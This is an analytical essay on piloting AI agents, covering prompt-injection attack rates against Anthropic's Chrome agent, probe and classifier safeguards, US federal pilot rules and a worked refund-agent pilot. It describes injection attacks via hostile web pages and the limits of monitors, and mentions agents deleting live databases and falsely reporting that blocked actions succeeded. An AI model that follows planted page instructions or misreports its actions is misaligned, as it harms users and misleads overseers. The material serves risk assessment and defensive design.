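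When a company explains a release only afterwards, readers can learn what evidence it had but not what result would have stopped the release. Suppose Anthropic had announced in August 2025 that every model it offered in the extension had to score below 2%. In November, Opus 4.5 would have passed at 1.4% and Sonnet 4.5 at 1.9%, but Haiku 4.5, the default model since October, would have failed at 2.4%. Anthropic would have had to withhold Haiku or admit that it was relaxing the limit, whereas all three models could pass a standard of "much closer to zero".

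Anthropic still disclosed more than its competitors did. VentureBeat (2026) compared the documents that four AI companies had published by the end of May and found no comparable browser figures from OpenAI, Google or Meta.

### The same safeguards on a harder test

A numerical limit would have had its own weakness, because test results depend heavily on who writes the attacks. By August 2026, no attack in Anthropic's original test succeeded against its newest models, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says the company therefore retired that test and now uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find flaws.

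The extra safeguards are probes, which scan content before the model acts on it, and the same kind of classifier that Claude Code's auto mode uses. Some of the figures for the original test come from @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供* (2026), a Japanese report on the release.

| Model and safeguards | Original test | Harder test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 with probes, the best available in November 2025 | 0% | 16.7% |
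| Opus 5 with no extra safeguards | 0% | 3.8% |
| Opus 5 with probes and classifier | Not reported | 0% |
| Fable 5 with probes and classifier | Not reported | 0.3% |

The first row is the most useful to a company choosing a test. The same setup looks perfect on one set of attacks and fails one time in six on another. (Anthropic's November figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.4% rather than 0% because it has since changed the grading and switched on the model's extended thinking.)

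In November 2025, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan gave an attacker a 4.7% chance of success against Opus 4.5 with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The benchmark didn't test the browser extension, but it shows that a rate per attempt can be misleading, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

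The zero for Opus 5 is much stronger evidence than the zero on the original test, but it has limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes 129 scenarios, each attempted ten times. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the agent could still be vulnerable in up to 2.3% of such scenarios, at 95% confidence (0.977¹²⁹ is about 5%). The sample also wasn't random. @IT reports that the red-teamers wrote the attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, whereas a real attacker would work on the current one. Anthropic was still setting up a live contest in which outsiders could attack Opus 5 when it published the system card.

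The result also depends more on the safeguards than on the model. In Anthropic's tests, the safeguards cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.08% (one success in 1,290 attempts) for Opus 4.8 and from 29.7% to 0% for Mythos 5. A company that builds its own browser agent on one of these models through the API can't assume it will get the lower rate, because the API doesn't include those safeguards, as VentureBeat points out.

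A good score against hostile web pages is also weak evidence that the extension itself is free of bugs. Travis Media's *Claude for Chrome* (2026), a personal blog post, relays a report by the security news site The Hacker News that one bug, which allowed forged tasks, was still unpatched in mid-July, although users who had kept approvals on would still see a confirmation.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls the result a big deal, partly because OpenAI had admitted that the problem may never be fully solved. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* is more cautious, telling users that the risk "is not zero" and that new attacks may succeed even though the tested ones failed.

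### Which restrictions survived

Anthropic loosened some of the pilot's restrictions at general release and kept others, and at least one is now tighter than it was in the pilot. The right-hand column is based on Anthropic's help pages as of November 2026.

| Subject | Pilot, August 2025 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult and pirated content | Blocked | Blocked |
| Financial sites | Blocked | The agent asks before opening them |
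| Publishing | Confirmation | Not among the actions that always need permission |
| Purchasing | Confirmation | Prohibited |
| Personal data | Confirmation before sharing | Permission before entering sensitive information; card and ID data prohibited |
| Permanent deletion | Not mentioned in the announcement | Permission required |

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. A user can approve each action, let a classifier approve them, or skip approvals, which leaves no automatic check on the actions. The classifier is the default in the newer side panel, which runs on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. The same mechanism let some clearly dangerous commands through in Claude Code. The guide advises users to watch closely, or return to manual approval, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

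After general release, Anthropic changed permanent deletion from a blocked action to one that requires the user's approval. At the end of August 2026, it still prohibited the agent from emptying the trash or deleting emails, files and messages. By mid-November, it allowed these actions with the user's explicit permission. The guide doesn't explain the change or cite a test of how well users judge such requests. A company should want that kind of evidence, because a user who allows the agent to delete the wrong folder can't get it back.

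The rules labelled "prohibited" also vary greatly in strength. Code can check a site's address against a list of blocked sites, although Anthropic admits that its list probably misses some. But the guide also prohibits the agent from "completing instructions from emails or web content", and the successful attacks show that code can't enforce that rule. Enforcement depends on the model, a probe or the classifier recognising which instructions came from the page.

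Even the rule on purchases is not entirely clear. Digital Trends' *Claude can now pull data from your browser tabs*, a report on an update in August 2026, says the agent asks permission before buying something, and the safety guide says users remain responsible for purchases the agent makes. A company that needs purchases to be impossible should give the agent a login with no saved card and no authority to place orders.

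### Learning from people who carry the risk

Anthropic argued that it needed a pilot because internal tests can't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way hostile content appears in practice. This is reasonable, since nobody at Anthropic could have listed every vendor portal and old expenses system that customers would open. Anthropic now says that some of the attacks it uses to train its models and safeguards come from real-world monitoring, and others from automated attackers and outside red-teamers.

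Anthropic hasn't said how many of those attacks came from real use, how many pilot users encountered one, or whether anyone lost data, so it's hard to tell what it learned from the pilot that it couldn't have learned from paid attackers. The harder test supports the objection, because red-teamers rather than customers produced the attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 one time in six. Anthropic could have commissioned more red-teaming before giving every Max subscriber access, although attackers in 2025 may not yet have known all the methods they used in 2026.

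The programmer Simon Willison doubted that any amount of testing would make such an extension safe. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) recalls writing two days before the launch that he expected the whole idea to be "fatally flawed", though he credits Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the risks. The year of falling attack rates since then is evidence against his prediction that nobody could build such an extension safely, but it doesn't disprove it, because a serious attack could still happen next month.

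The first 1,000 users had volunteered and could read the 11.2% attack success rate Anthropic had published, but the colleagues and relatives whose messages were in their inboxes had not agreed to the risk. Anthropic also makes users responsible for everything the agent does for them, including messages it sends. Anthropic can learn from a successful attack, but the user has to answer for the damage.

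A more cautious first stage could have kept much of the benefit. The agent could have read pages and prepared actions while the extension blocked it from sending, deleting or buying anything. Real hostile text would still have reached the model, and Anthropic could have counted how often the agent proposed to obey it. Anthropic would have learned less about how people want to use a finished product, and fewer people would have volunteered to test an agent that couldn't finish a task. But it was recruiting only 1,000 users, and with an attack success rate of 11.2%, the restriction would have been worthwhile.

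### Anthropic's release and a customer's rollout

Anthropic now leaves part of the decision about what to block to its customers. Since December 2025, administrators on Team and Enterprise plans have been able to switch the extension on or off and choose which sites it may open. Enterprise companies that use custom roles can also limit it to certain roles.

In August 2026, Anthropic left the extension off for Enterprise customers until an administrator enabled it. By November, Anthropic had it on by default "unless you've already disabled it". That wording doesn't make clear whether the extension was turned on at companies that had never changed the old default, so their administrators should check the setting. For organisations that have enabled Anthropic's HIPAA configuration for US health data, the extension remains off until an owner turns it on, and even then it can't open any site until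 the owner allows it.

General release means that a developer is willing to offer a product widely, not that a particular company's use of it is safe. Anthropic's release announcement recommends the agent for internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals, but its safety guide strongly advises against using it on work accounts with sensitive company data, which many internal dashboards contain. The extension's beta status is also unclear, which matters to companies that bar beta software. Diario TI's *Anthropic abre Claude in Chrome a todos sus planes pagos* (2026) reported that the help centre and Chrome's store still called it a beta the day after general release, and the safety guide still did in November.

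Anthropic suggests that customers running their own pilot permit only a short list of sites, limit which employees can install the extension, and give each of those employees the safety guide. The company should then "gather feedback and expand access over time". Anthropic doesn't specify what feedback should stop the expansion, which is also a gap in its own pilot. Feedback is also likely to miss attacks that employees don't notice.

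VentureBeat advises buyers to run their own injection test and set a pass mark beforehand, since a vendor's figures come from the vendor's environments. For example, if an accounts team wants the agent to collect invoices from a supplier's portal, the company could build a copy of the portal, plant harmless instructions where suppliers can write comments, and count how often the agent follows them. It should repeat the test for each model employees can select.

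The team's logins matter as much as the test. If the clerk who runs the agent can also approve payments, hostile text in a comment could get the agent to approve one. A separate browser profile, logged in to an account that can only view invoices, would limit the damage of a successful attack. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* describes another option, a browser inside the desktop app that gives the agent no access to the user's own tabs and logins. The company can then log the agent in to the supplier's portal and nothing else.

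## Government rules that treat a pilot differently from release

Anthropic decided for itself when its browser agent was ready for more users, but US federal agencies must follow written rules, which let a pilot start with fewer safeguards than a full release. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued these rules in April 2025 in memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memo doesn't bind companies, but they can copy or improve on its pilot conditions.

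M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memo and appears to be still in force. In July 2026, OMB's list of memoranda included it and showed no amendment or replacement. In August, the Office of Personnel Management was still advising agencies on which hiring tools fall under M-25-21's stricter rules, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). A September order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but they don't have to reissue older documents, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026).

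### What counts as high-impact

The stricter rules apply only to "high-impact AI". This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
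- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

Suppose an agency wants an agent to read loan applications and recommend which to approve. M-25-21 presumes that AI used to decide on federal loans is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the decision. The agent can still be high-impact even if an employee makes the final decision. But if the agent only sorts the documents and the employee judges the application independently, the agency can document why the use isn't high-impact.

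According to FedScoop, the personnel office thinks AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, although M-25-21 presumes that pre-employment screening is. Both can be right if recruiters form their own view of each applicant. But if they accept nearly every recommendation, as Claude Code's users accept nearly every permission request, the AI is effectively making the decision.

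### What agencies must do before and during use

For high-impact AI, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

| Practice | What it involves | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Tests that reflect expected real-world results, and a plan for reducing risks | Before use |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, data, possible harms, costs, an independent review and a signature accepting the risk | Before use, then updated |
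| Monitoring | Checks for harm, security problems and changes in the system or its setting | During use |
| Operator training | Training specific to the system, repeated periodically | Before and during use |
| Human oversight | Oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable | During use |
| Appeals | Timely human review for people affected, where appropriate | During use |
| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | During design and use |

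Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place, and they must safely stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. The independent reviewer can work for the agency but can't have helped develop the system. M-25-21 sets no maximum error rate, so an agency could complete the testing and still accept a weak result.

### The pilot exemption, clause by clause

A pilot for a proposed use is exempt from these practices if it meets four conditions.

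M-25-21 requires the pilot to be "of limited scale and duration" but sets no maximum for either. A pilot with 200 loan applicants over three months would clearly qualify, but an agency might claim that one with 20,000 applicants over two years does too.

The agency's chief AI officer must also certify that the pilot may go ahead, which makes the officer responsible for its start. The agency must track the certification centrally. Vought doesn't list what evidence the officer needs to see.

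Where possible, people who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. An applicant who chats with the loan agent would get that choice. An applicant whose file the agent reads in the background might not count as interacting with it, even though they could be denied the loan because of its mistake. The colleagues whose emails Claude for Chrome could read were in a similar position.

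Finally, the agency must still apply the minimum practices "where practicable", which makes the exemption much narrower. The agency could easily run the loan agent on 500 old applications before giving it a new one, so it shouldn't skip that test just because it calls the project a pilot. It might reasonably leave the full impact assessment until it knows how applicants use the system. But M-25-21 doesn't specify how to decide what is practicable, so an agency in a hurry may decide that very few of the practices are.

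### A pilot is not a waiver

An agency can also ask its chief AI officer to waive one or more of the practices. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that OMB kept this process from the earlier memo. It has different conditions from the pilot exemption:

| | Pilot exemption | Waiver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | A proposed use, at limited scale and duration | A specific AI application or component, with no set limit on scale |
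| What the agency must show | That the pilot meets the four conditions | In writing, that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations |
| Renewal | None specified | The chief AI officer must recertify it every year |
| Reporting | Central tracking | Central tracking, a report to OMB within 30 days and a public summary |

A waiver comes up for review every year, but M-25-21 sets no date for reviewing a pilot again, so the pilot, though temporary, has the weaker check on how long it lasts. OMB has set expiry dates elsewhere. M-25-21 ends the council of chief AI officers after five years unless OMB's director extends it, and OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) lapses after two years on similar terms.

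### What agencies record about their pilots

Agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells them to label each use as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. For a pilot, they give the start date but no planned end date. The questions about testing, independent review and fail-safes apply only to fully deployed high-impact uses.

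When an agency ends a pilot it has already reported, it lists the use as retired in the next inventory and can drop it from later inventories. The form has no question about why the pilot ended or what the agency learned. A pilot that starts and ends between two inventories may never appear, because "retired" covers only uses the agency reported the year before.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) commits in its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) to stopping any deployed high-impact tool that misses the April 2026 deadline until the tool complies. The plan doesn't describe how HHS certifies a pilot or what happens when one ends. HHS intended to develop risk practices for uses as they "mature from pilot to development", which presumably meant deployment. Under M-25-21, a high-impact use that leaves the pilot stage has to meet the seven practices, get a waiver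 or stop.

These gaps affect many projects. The inventory published in April 2026 lists 3,611 uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026), and FedScoop reports that most were still in pre-deployment or pilot stages. Many may not be high-impact, and some agencies probably test their pilots thoroughly, but an outsider can't tell from the inventory. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) argues more generally that M-25-21 makes consistent implementation harder by leaving so much to each agency.

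### Singapore's order: test, then open gradually

IMDA's framework for agents has no pilot exemption. It advises companies to test an agent before any deployment, then roll it out gradually and keep testing. The tests should cover whether the agent completes its task, follows procedures, asks for approval when required, calls the right tools with the right inputs, and handles errors. Companies should examine the whole workflow as well as the final result.

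Google and several Singapore government agencies tested an agent that helps people apply for social assistance. In many cases, the agent included personal details that the application didn't need. Its recorded reasoning suggested that it sometimes considered them relevant or assumed it had to use everything it received. A test that only checked whether the agent had completed the form would have missed this.

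IMDA suggests three ways to limit the first stage of a rollout:

- **Users:** start with trained or experienced people.
- **Tools:** start with more secure, approved MCP servers.
- **Systems:** start with lower-risk internal ones.

GovTech limited all three when it introduced its coding assistants. A company should be a little careful with the first, because experienced users may turn on automatic approval more often, as experienced Claude Code users do. A pilot that relies on approvals would do better with people who know the work and have shown that they catch planted errors.

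IMDA also advises companies to define what triggers a new review, including changes in the agent's model or tools, its business setting, its performance and the regulations that apply to it. Small changes, such as refining a prompt, can get a lighter review. A new model or more autonomy may need a full review, and a change that affects high-stakes decisions may require an immediate new risk assessment.

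The size of an edit is a poor guide to which review it needs. In the earlier example, rewording a returns policy caused many wrong refunds. IMDA warns that small modifications can cascade, so a company should ask which actions a change could affect. If the agent can pay refunds, the company should test even a one-word change to the agent's refund instructions.

M-25-21 has a similar concept, "significant modification", which includes significant changes to a system's context, scope or purpose as well as to its software. Extending the loan agent from 200 volunteers to every applicant would arguably qualify, even if the agency didn't change the code.

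### Why a pilot can start with less evidence

The best argument for treating pilots differently is that a limit can do some of the work of evidence. Suppose a company lets an agent pay at most 100 refunds of up to $50 each. The most it can pay out wrongly is

*100 × $50 = $5,000*

This is true even if the agent gets every refund wrong, so the company doesn't need to know the error rate to decide whether it can afford the pilot. It does need evidence that the gate enforces both limits.

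At 20,000 refunds a month, the same agent could wrongly pay out $1 million a month. The company now depends on a low error rate, so it needs evidence that the rate is low. The pilot can supply some of that evidence. If the company required all of it before the pilot, it might never learn how the agent handles real customers.

This supports M-25-21's exemption for many uses. It also explains why agencies need to enforce limits on scale and duration, not just document them. An agency that raises the number of applicants from 200 to 20,000 has removed most of the reason for accepting less evidence, even if it still calls the project a pilot.

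### When one action can do all the damage

The argument fails for an action that can do its full damage the first time. If PocketOS had called its agent's task a pilot and limited it to one user and one week, the agent could still have deleted the live database.

Limiting the number of tasks does make such an accident less likely. If an agent wrongly deletes a production database once in every 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one deletion in a pilot of 100 tasks is

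*1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%*

A roughly 10% chance of losing a database is high, but the company would still probably finish its 100-task pilot without an accident and might conclude that the agent was safe. At general release, with 10,000 tasks, at least one deletion would be almost certain.

So a small pilot doesn't justify starting early, because it doesn't limit the loss to what the company can bear and its success is weak evidence about the risk. The same applies to an agent that only five employees can use but that can email every customer or give someone administrator rights over every system. "Limited scale" has to mean limits on the reach of each action as well as on the number of users.

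M-25-21 doesn't explicitly require this. It requires pilots to apply the minimum practices where practicable, which could include a fail-safe, but the fail-safe requirement also applies only "when practicable". A company should set a firmer condition that no single action in the pilot may cause a loss the company couldn't accept.

The company can meet that condition by narrowing the action, for example by letting the agent delete only copies, or only volumes that staff have shown they can restore. Or it can keep the action blocked and pilot the agent's other actions. The IRS, the US tax agency, uses Salesforce's agents to process customer requests, and a Salesforce executive has said the agents won't pay out funds or make final decisions, according to ExecutiveGov. If code enforces that limit, the IRS can learn how well the agents handle requests without risking a wrong payment.

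If neither works, the evidence has to come before the pilot, from tests of the gate and of recovery in a realistic copy.

### Pilots that never end

A pilot can become permanent without anyone deciding it should. Employees get used to the agent, the person who approved it moves to another job, and a three-month trial is still running two years later. The company then has a general release supported only by the evidence used to approve a pilot.

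Nobody has published a count of federal AI uses that have remained pilots for years. The large number of pilots in the inventory doesn't show that this is common, since many could be new. But the inventory includes start dates, so a researcher could look for uses that began years ago and are still labeled pilots. Agencies have an incentive to keep that label, because once they call a high-impact use "deployed", they must follow the full set of practices and answer more questions.

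If a pilot has an expiry date, the agent stops on that date unless someone makes a case for continuing, rather than running until someone stops it. The date should be in the access system as well as the approval document. If the agent's permission to issue refunds expires on 31 March, the pilot ends that day even if nobody remembers the document.

Terminal 3, a company cited in IMDA's framework, describes a short-lived approval for a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that covers only that cycle. It specifies which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. Unless the director issues a new credential, the agent has no authority the next month. A company could use the same kind of expiring approval in a pilot, though this is Terminal 3's own account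 and includes no error figures.

Renewal can also become a habit, and a director who has signed eleven credentials may sign the twelfth without reading it. For a pilot, the approver should have to compare the results with exit criteria the company set at the start, and someone outside the project should check the comparison, as with M-25-21's independent review. It would also help to allow only one extension, after which the company would have to release the agent properly, narrow what it can do, or end the pilot.

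The approver should be a named person with a deputy. A committee can't easily explain why a pilot is still running, and a single person may be on leave when the pilot expires. Any safeguard that the company plans to remove later should also have an approver. Stability Solutions, another company in the framework, has employees vet outsiders' messages before its public-facing agent receives them, and expects this to become unnecessary as the agent improves. Someone should have to decide when the agent has improved enough, or employees may just stop vetting messages when they get busy.

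An expiry date could switch off an agent people depend on, which is a real risk if the agent answers urgent requests and the approver misses the deadline. The company can warn everyone two weeks ahead and have the agent go back to drafting when its permission runs out. Staff would then have more work until someone decided whether to renew the permission, which gives them a good reason to ask for a decision.

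## A worked decision for one customer-support agent

Penhallow and its business figures are invented. The company sells bookkeeping software to 500,000 small businesses for $40 a month each. In an ordinary month, its support staff pay 20,000 refunds of $40 and permanently delete 67 accounts at customers' request. Penhallow wants an AI agent that can read accounts, draft and send replies, issue refunds, cancel plans, delete accounts and change user roles.

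Each account has an owner, who controls everything in it. It may also have other users, such as an outside bookkeeper who can see the records but can't change who else sees them.

### Sorting the actions

| Action | Severity of a mistake | Reversibility | Reach | Can a person review it? | Pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the account of the customer who is writing | Low, with card numbers hidden | None if data leaks | One business | No, there are too many lookups | Allow |
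| Draft a reply | Very low | Full | Nobody outside Penhallow | Yes | Allow |
| Send an approved template | Low | Partial | Everyone who asks the same question | Yes, once per template | Allow |
| Send a reply in its own words | Moderate | Partial | One business, or many if the error repeats | Yes, beside the written policy | Hold |
| Refund up to $40 | Low | Poor once the money has gone | One payment, or many if the error repeats | Yes, in about a minute | Hold |
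| Cancel a plan from the end of the paid month | Moderate | Full until that date | One business | Yes, but it is rarely worth it | Allow |
| Delete an account | Very high | None | One business and all its users | Partly, since identity is hard to judge | Block |
| Change a user's role | High | The role, but not what the person saw | One business's records | Poorly | Block |

Penhallow holds even a $40 refund because it doesn't yet know how often the agent would propose a wrong one. It can find out by having people check the proposals.

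Penhallow lets the agent cancel a plan only by setting it to end when the paid month runs out, and only if that date is at least seven days away. The customer gets an email with a link to undo the cancellation. The agent can't cancel a plan immediately because that could lock a business out of its books on the day its taxes are due.

In the pilot, the agent prepares each deletion request, and an employee deletes the account from their own login. Penhallow could put deletion on hold for review as well, since reviewing 67 requests a month is little work. But it loses little by having employees do the deletions, because at ten minutes each, all 67 take about 11 hours a month.

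Role changes are hard to review from a support ticket. Suppose a bookkeeper writes that the owner has left and asks to take over the account. The ticket looks the same whether the owner has retired or has just fired the bookkeeper.

### The pilot approval

Penhallow's approval fits on one page:

> From 1 March to 31 May 2027, the agent may handle support requests from 5,000 customers on monthly plans who have agreed to take part and can ask for a person at any time. It may read the account of the customer who is writing, draft replies, send approved templates, and cancel plans from the end of the paid month. It may also propose refunds and replies in its own words, but one of eight trained employees must review each one before it goes out. Its login has no permission to delete accounts or change roles. Refunds are limited to $40 each, one per customer, 20 a day, and 1,000 over the pilot,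 and cancellations to 20 a day. Ingrid Bakke, head of support, approves the pilot and is responsible for it, and Paul Denny decides when she is away. Any support employee may stop the agent. It stops automatically if a deletion or role change runs under its login, or if one customer's data reaches another. Refund proposals stop if three in one week are wrong. The agent's login expires on 31 May. After the pilot, refunds up to $40 may go out without review only if two people have checked 600 proposals and found none wrong, and every control has passed its test. If one of the 600 is wrong, Bakke may extend the pilot once, by two months, and the limit becomes one wrong proposal in 950.

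The pilot's size depends on how much evidence it has to produce. About 4% of Penhallow's customers get a refund each month, so 5,000 customers should produce about 200 proposals a month, or 600 in three months. The caps also limit the loss to $40,000 even if every refund is wrong and the reviewers approve them all.

The stop conditions vary with the severity of the harm. This is consistent with IMDA's advice that minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while the agent may need to be halted after a serious one until a person has assessed it. Three wrong refund proposals are a reason to stop refunds, but not to stop the agent from telling customers where to find an invoice.

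### What 600 clean refund proposals prove

Suppose the pilot produces 600 refund proposals and the checkers find nothing wrong with any of them. As with the 300 drafts about device limits, that still leaves room for a small error rate, *p*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of *n* clean cases in a row falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

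*p ≈ 3/n*

In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson explain this "Rule of Three" for hospitals that have changed a procedure and seen no harm since. They say it needs at least 30 observations.

For Penhallow, 3/600 is 0.5%, which allows up to 100 wrong refunds among 20,000 a month. At $40 each, those would cost $4,000. Reviewing all 20,000 would cost $40,000 at the $2 a review assumed in the earlier threshold formula, so Penhallow can reasonably stop reviewing them. It should keep the daily cap, because a clean pilot can't rule out a later mistake that the agent repeats with every customer.

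The $4,000 a month is an upper bound, so the expected loss is lower. Quigley and colleagues suggest 2/(5*n*) as a better single estimate after no errors, which here gives 0.07%, or about 13 wrong refunds and $530 a month. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations. Penhallow would make that mistake if it budgeted $4,000 a month for wrong refunds, or if it rejected a useful agent because the upper bound was too high when a longer pilot might have lowered it.

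The second chance in the approval makes it easier for an error-prone agent to pass. An agent that is wrong exactly 0.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of making 600 proposals without an error. Also allowing one error in 950 raises its chance of passing to about 7.5%. If Penhallow instead restarted the count after every error, with no limit on attempts, any agent that is sometimes right would eventually pass.

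### When a clean count misleads

The calculation assumes that somebody would have noticed an error. For studies of medical side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was, as well as how many patients researchers followed and for how long. Penhallow can put a number on thoroughness. If checkers notice a share *r* of errors, a clean run limits only the errors they notice, *r × p*, to 3/*n*. The bound on all errors is therefore

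*p ≈ 3/(r × n)*

If the checkers notice 80% of errors, the bound on wrong refunds rises to 0.625%, or 125 a month. If they notice only 13.6%, as testers did in Anthropic's study of approval prompts, it rises to 3.7%, or about 735 wrong refunds and $29,400 a month. Because checkers can miss errors, two people check each proposal. The second should see the payment history and the refund policy, but not the first person's decision.

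Penhallow can estimate *r* by planting wrong proposals, which don't count towards the 600. It should plant several kinds. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers planted faults in the records of clinical agents. One automated grader caught 91% of them but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. A rule-based checker combined with a majority vote of language models caught 97%. The refund equivalent of the skipped laboratory check is an agent proposing the right amount without looking at the payment history.

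The cases also have to be independent. If a billing fault charges 400 pilot customers twice and the agent correctly refunds them all, it has mostly repeated one decision. Penhallow should count those refunds as one case, or a handful, and wait for more cases.

The mix of cases also matters because the bound is looser for smaller groups. Suppose only 60 of the 600 proposals involve customers who say they cancelled before the charge. The bound for that group is 3/60, so the agent could be wrong about up to one in twenty of them. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a drug-safety review, applies the same rule to age and gender subgroups, using each group's own count.

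### Rejected proposals are still errors

Suppose reviewers correctly reject six of the 600 proposals, and no wrong refund goes out. A manager could accurately report no wrong payments in the pilot, but Penhallow wants to remove the reviewers, so this decision depends on how many wrong refunds the agent would pay without them. It would have paid all six, or 1% of the proposals. At 20,000 refunds a month, that rate means 200 wrong refunds, totaling $8,000.

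Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that human review no longer serves as a backstop once an agent's output becomes the final action. They argue that an agent that is right 90% of the time may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable acting without human review.

Penhallow should therefore count a proposal as wrong if a reviewer correctly rejected it or had to change the amount. Reviewers make mistakes too, so someone outside the support team should settle cases where the two checkers disagree. The same person should also check refunds the agent refused to propose. Otherwise, an agent that denies refunds to customers who deserve them could pass with no recorded errors.

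*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), Salesforce's test of agents that handle customer records, fails an agent for attempting a prohibited action even if the tool rejects it. Penhallow doesn't need a rule that strict to estimate how much money it could lose, because the coded gate will still be there after the pilot. But it should log those attempts, since a sudden increase may mean that the agent has misread a policy or that somebody is manipulating it.

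The Salesforce test is also a reason to check both the reply and the account. In one run, the agent charged a customer twice for a $15.50 order. Its reply, choice of actions and their order all passed, and the error showed only in the final account state, which had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. For four systems that Banerjee and colleagues examined, grading only the replies overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

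Penhallow shouldn't expect 600 clean proposals at the first attempt. Customer support was the hardest of the nine business areas in the test, and the sixteen systems completed an average of 56% of its tasks. But many of those tasks are more complicated than a $40 refund, and some failures would cost a company nothing.

### Why clean deletions don't lift the block

The same calculation gives a much less useful answer for deletion. The pilot group would take about 25 years to produce 200 deletion requests, so suppose Penhallow instead tests the agent on 200 past requests from all its customers, without deleting anything, and finds no errors. The upper bound on the error rate is then 3/200, or 1.5%. At 67 deletions a month, the agent could still make up to about one wrong deletion a month.

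A wrong refund costs Penhallow $40, but a wrong deletion could destroy years of a customer's financial records. Penhallow might also want more than 95% confidence before it takes that risk. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes about 4.6, and the bound on deletions rises to 2.3%.

To get the 95% bound down to one wrong deletion a year, Penhallow would need about 2,400 clean cases, which is three years of requests from its entire customer base. It would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

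Changing the action is much faster. Instead of deleting an account, the agent could deactivate it and email the owner, and Penhallow's systems would delete the data 30 days later unless the owner objected. As with Railway's delayed deletion, Penhallow could then reverse a mistake if somebody noticed it in time. Once Penhallow has shown that it can restore a deactivated account, one wrong request a month might mean locking out a customer and apologizing. The delay has to fit within any legal deadline for erasing personal data.

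Additional clean cases would be even weaker evidence for unblocking role changes because, as at Dayos, few would come from people trying to deceive the agent. Fraudsters will start writing to Penhallow's agent once it can change an account's owner and they hear about it.

Penhallow needs a tested control here. The agent could prepare the change and send it to the current owner, who would confirm it while logged in. The agent's login would still have no permission to change roles. If the owner really has died or left, an employee would have to examine the documents.

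So volume can justify lifting the hold on small refunds and loosening the hold on free-text replies one topic at a time. Lifting the blocks on deletion and role changes requires replacing those actions with different ones or adding a control that works even when the agent is wrong.

### Testing each control

Penhallow runs these tests on a copy of its systems before the pilot, except the last, which it needs only before it lets the agent deactivate accounts.

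| Control | What the testers do | What should happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to one account | Write from one account and ask for an invoice from a business with almost the same name | The account system refuses, and none of the other business's data reaches the model |
| Templates | Put an extra sentence in the field for the customer's name | The sending tool rejects it |
| Refund caps | Propose $41, then a second refund to one customer, then the 21st of the day | No money moves |
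| Hold for approval | Request a refund when Bakke, Denny and all eight reviewers are away | The request expires unpaid, the customer gets a template about the delay, and the case joins the next day's queue |
| Block on deletion | Ask the agent to delete a test account, then send the deletion command directly with the agent's login | The account still opens, and the log contains every attempt that reached the system |
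| Block on role changes | Ask the agent to make a bookkeeper the owner, then send that command directly too | The roles stay the same |
| Stop switch | Press it while ten approved refunds are waiting to go out | None of the ten goes out |
| Expiry date | Set a test login to expire in five minutes and use it after six | Every request fails |
| 30-day deactivation | Deactivate a test account and restore it on day 29 | All the records are there, and the owner can log in |

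The deletion test needs the direct command because a refusal from the agent doesn't show whether its login could have deleted the account.

A control can pass while the agent misleads the customer about what happened. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) has several realistic cases that Penhallow could adapt. In one, a user asks the agent to issue a credit and confirm it to the customer, but no tool can issue credits. In another, the customer claims in a ticket comment that an employee already agreed to a full refund. In a third, the system blocks the agent's reply, and the agent fails if it reports that the reply went out.

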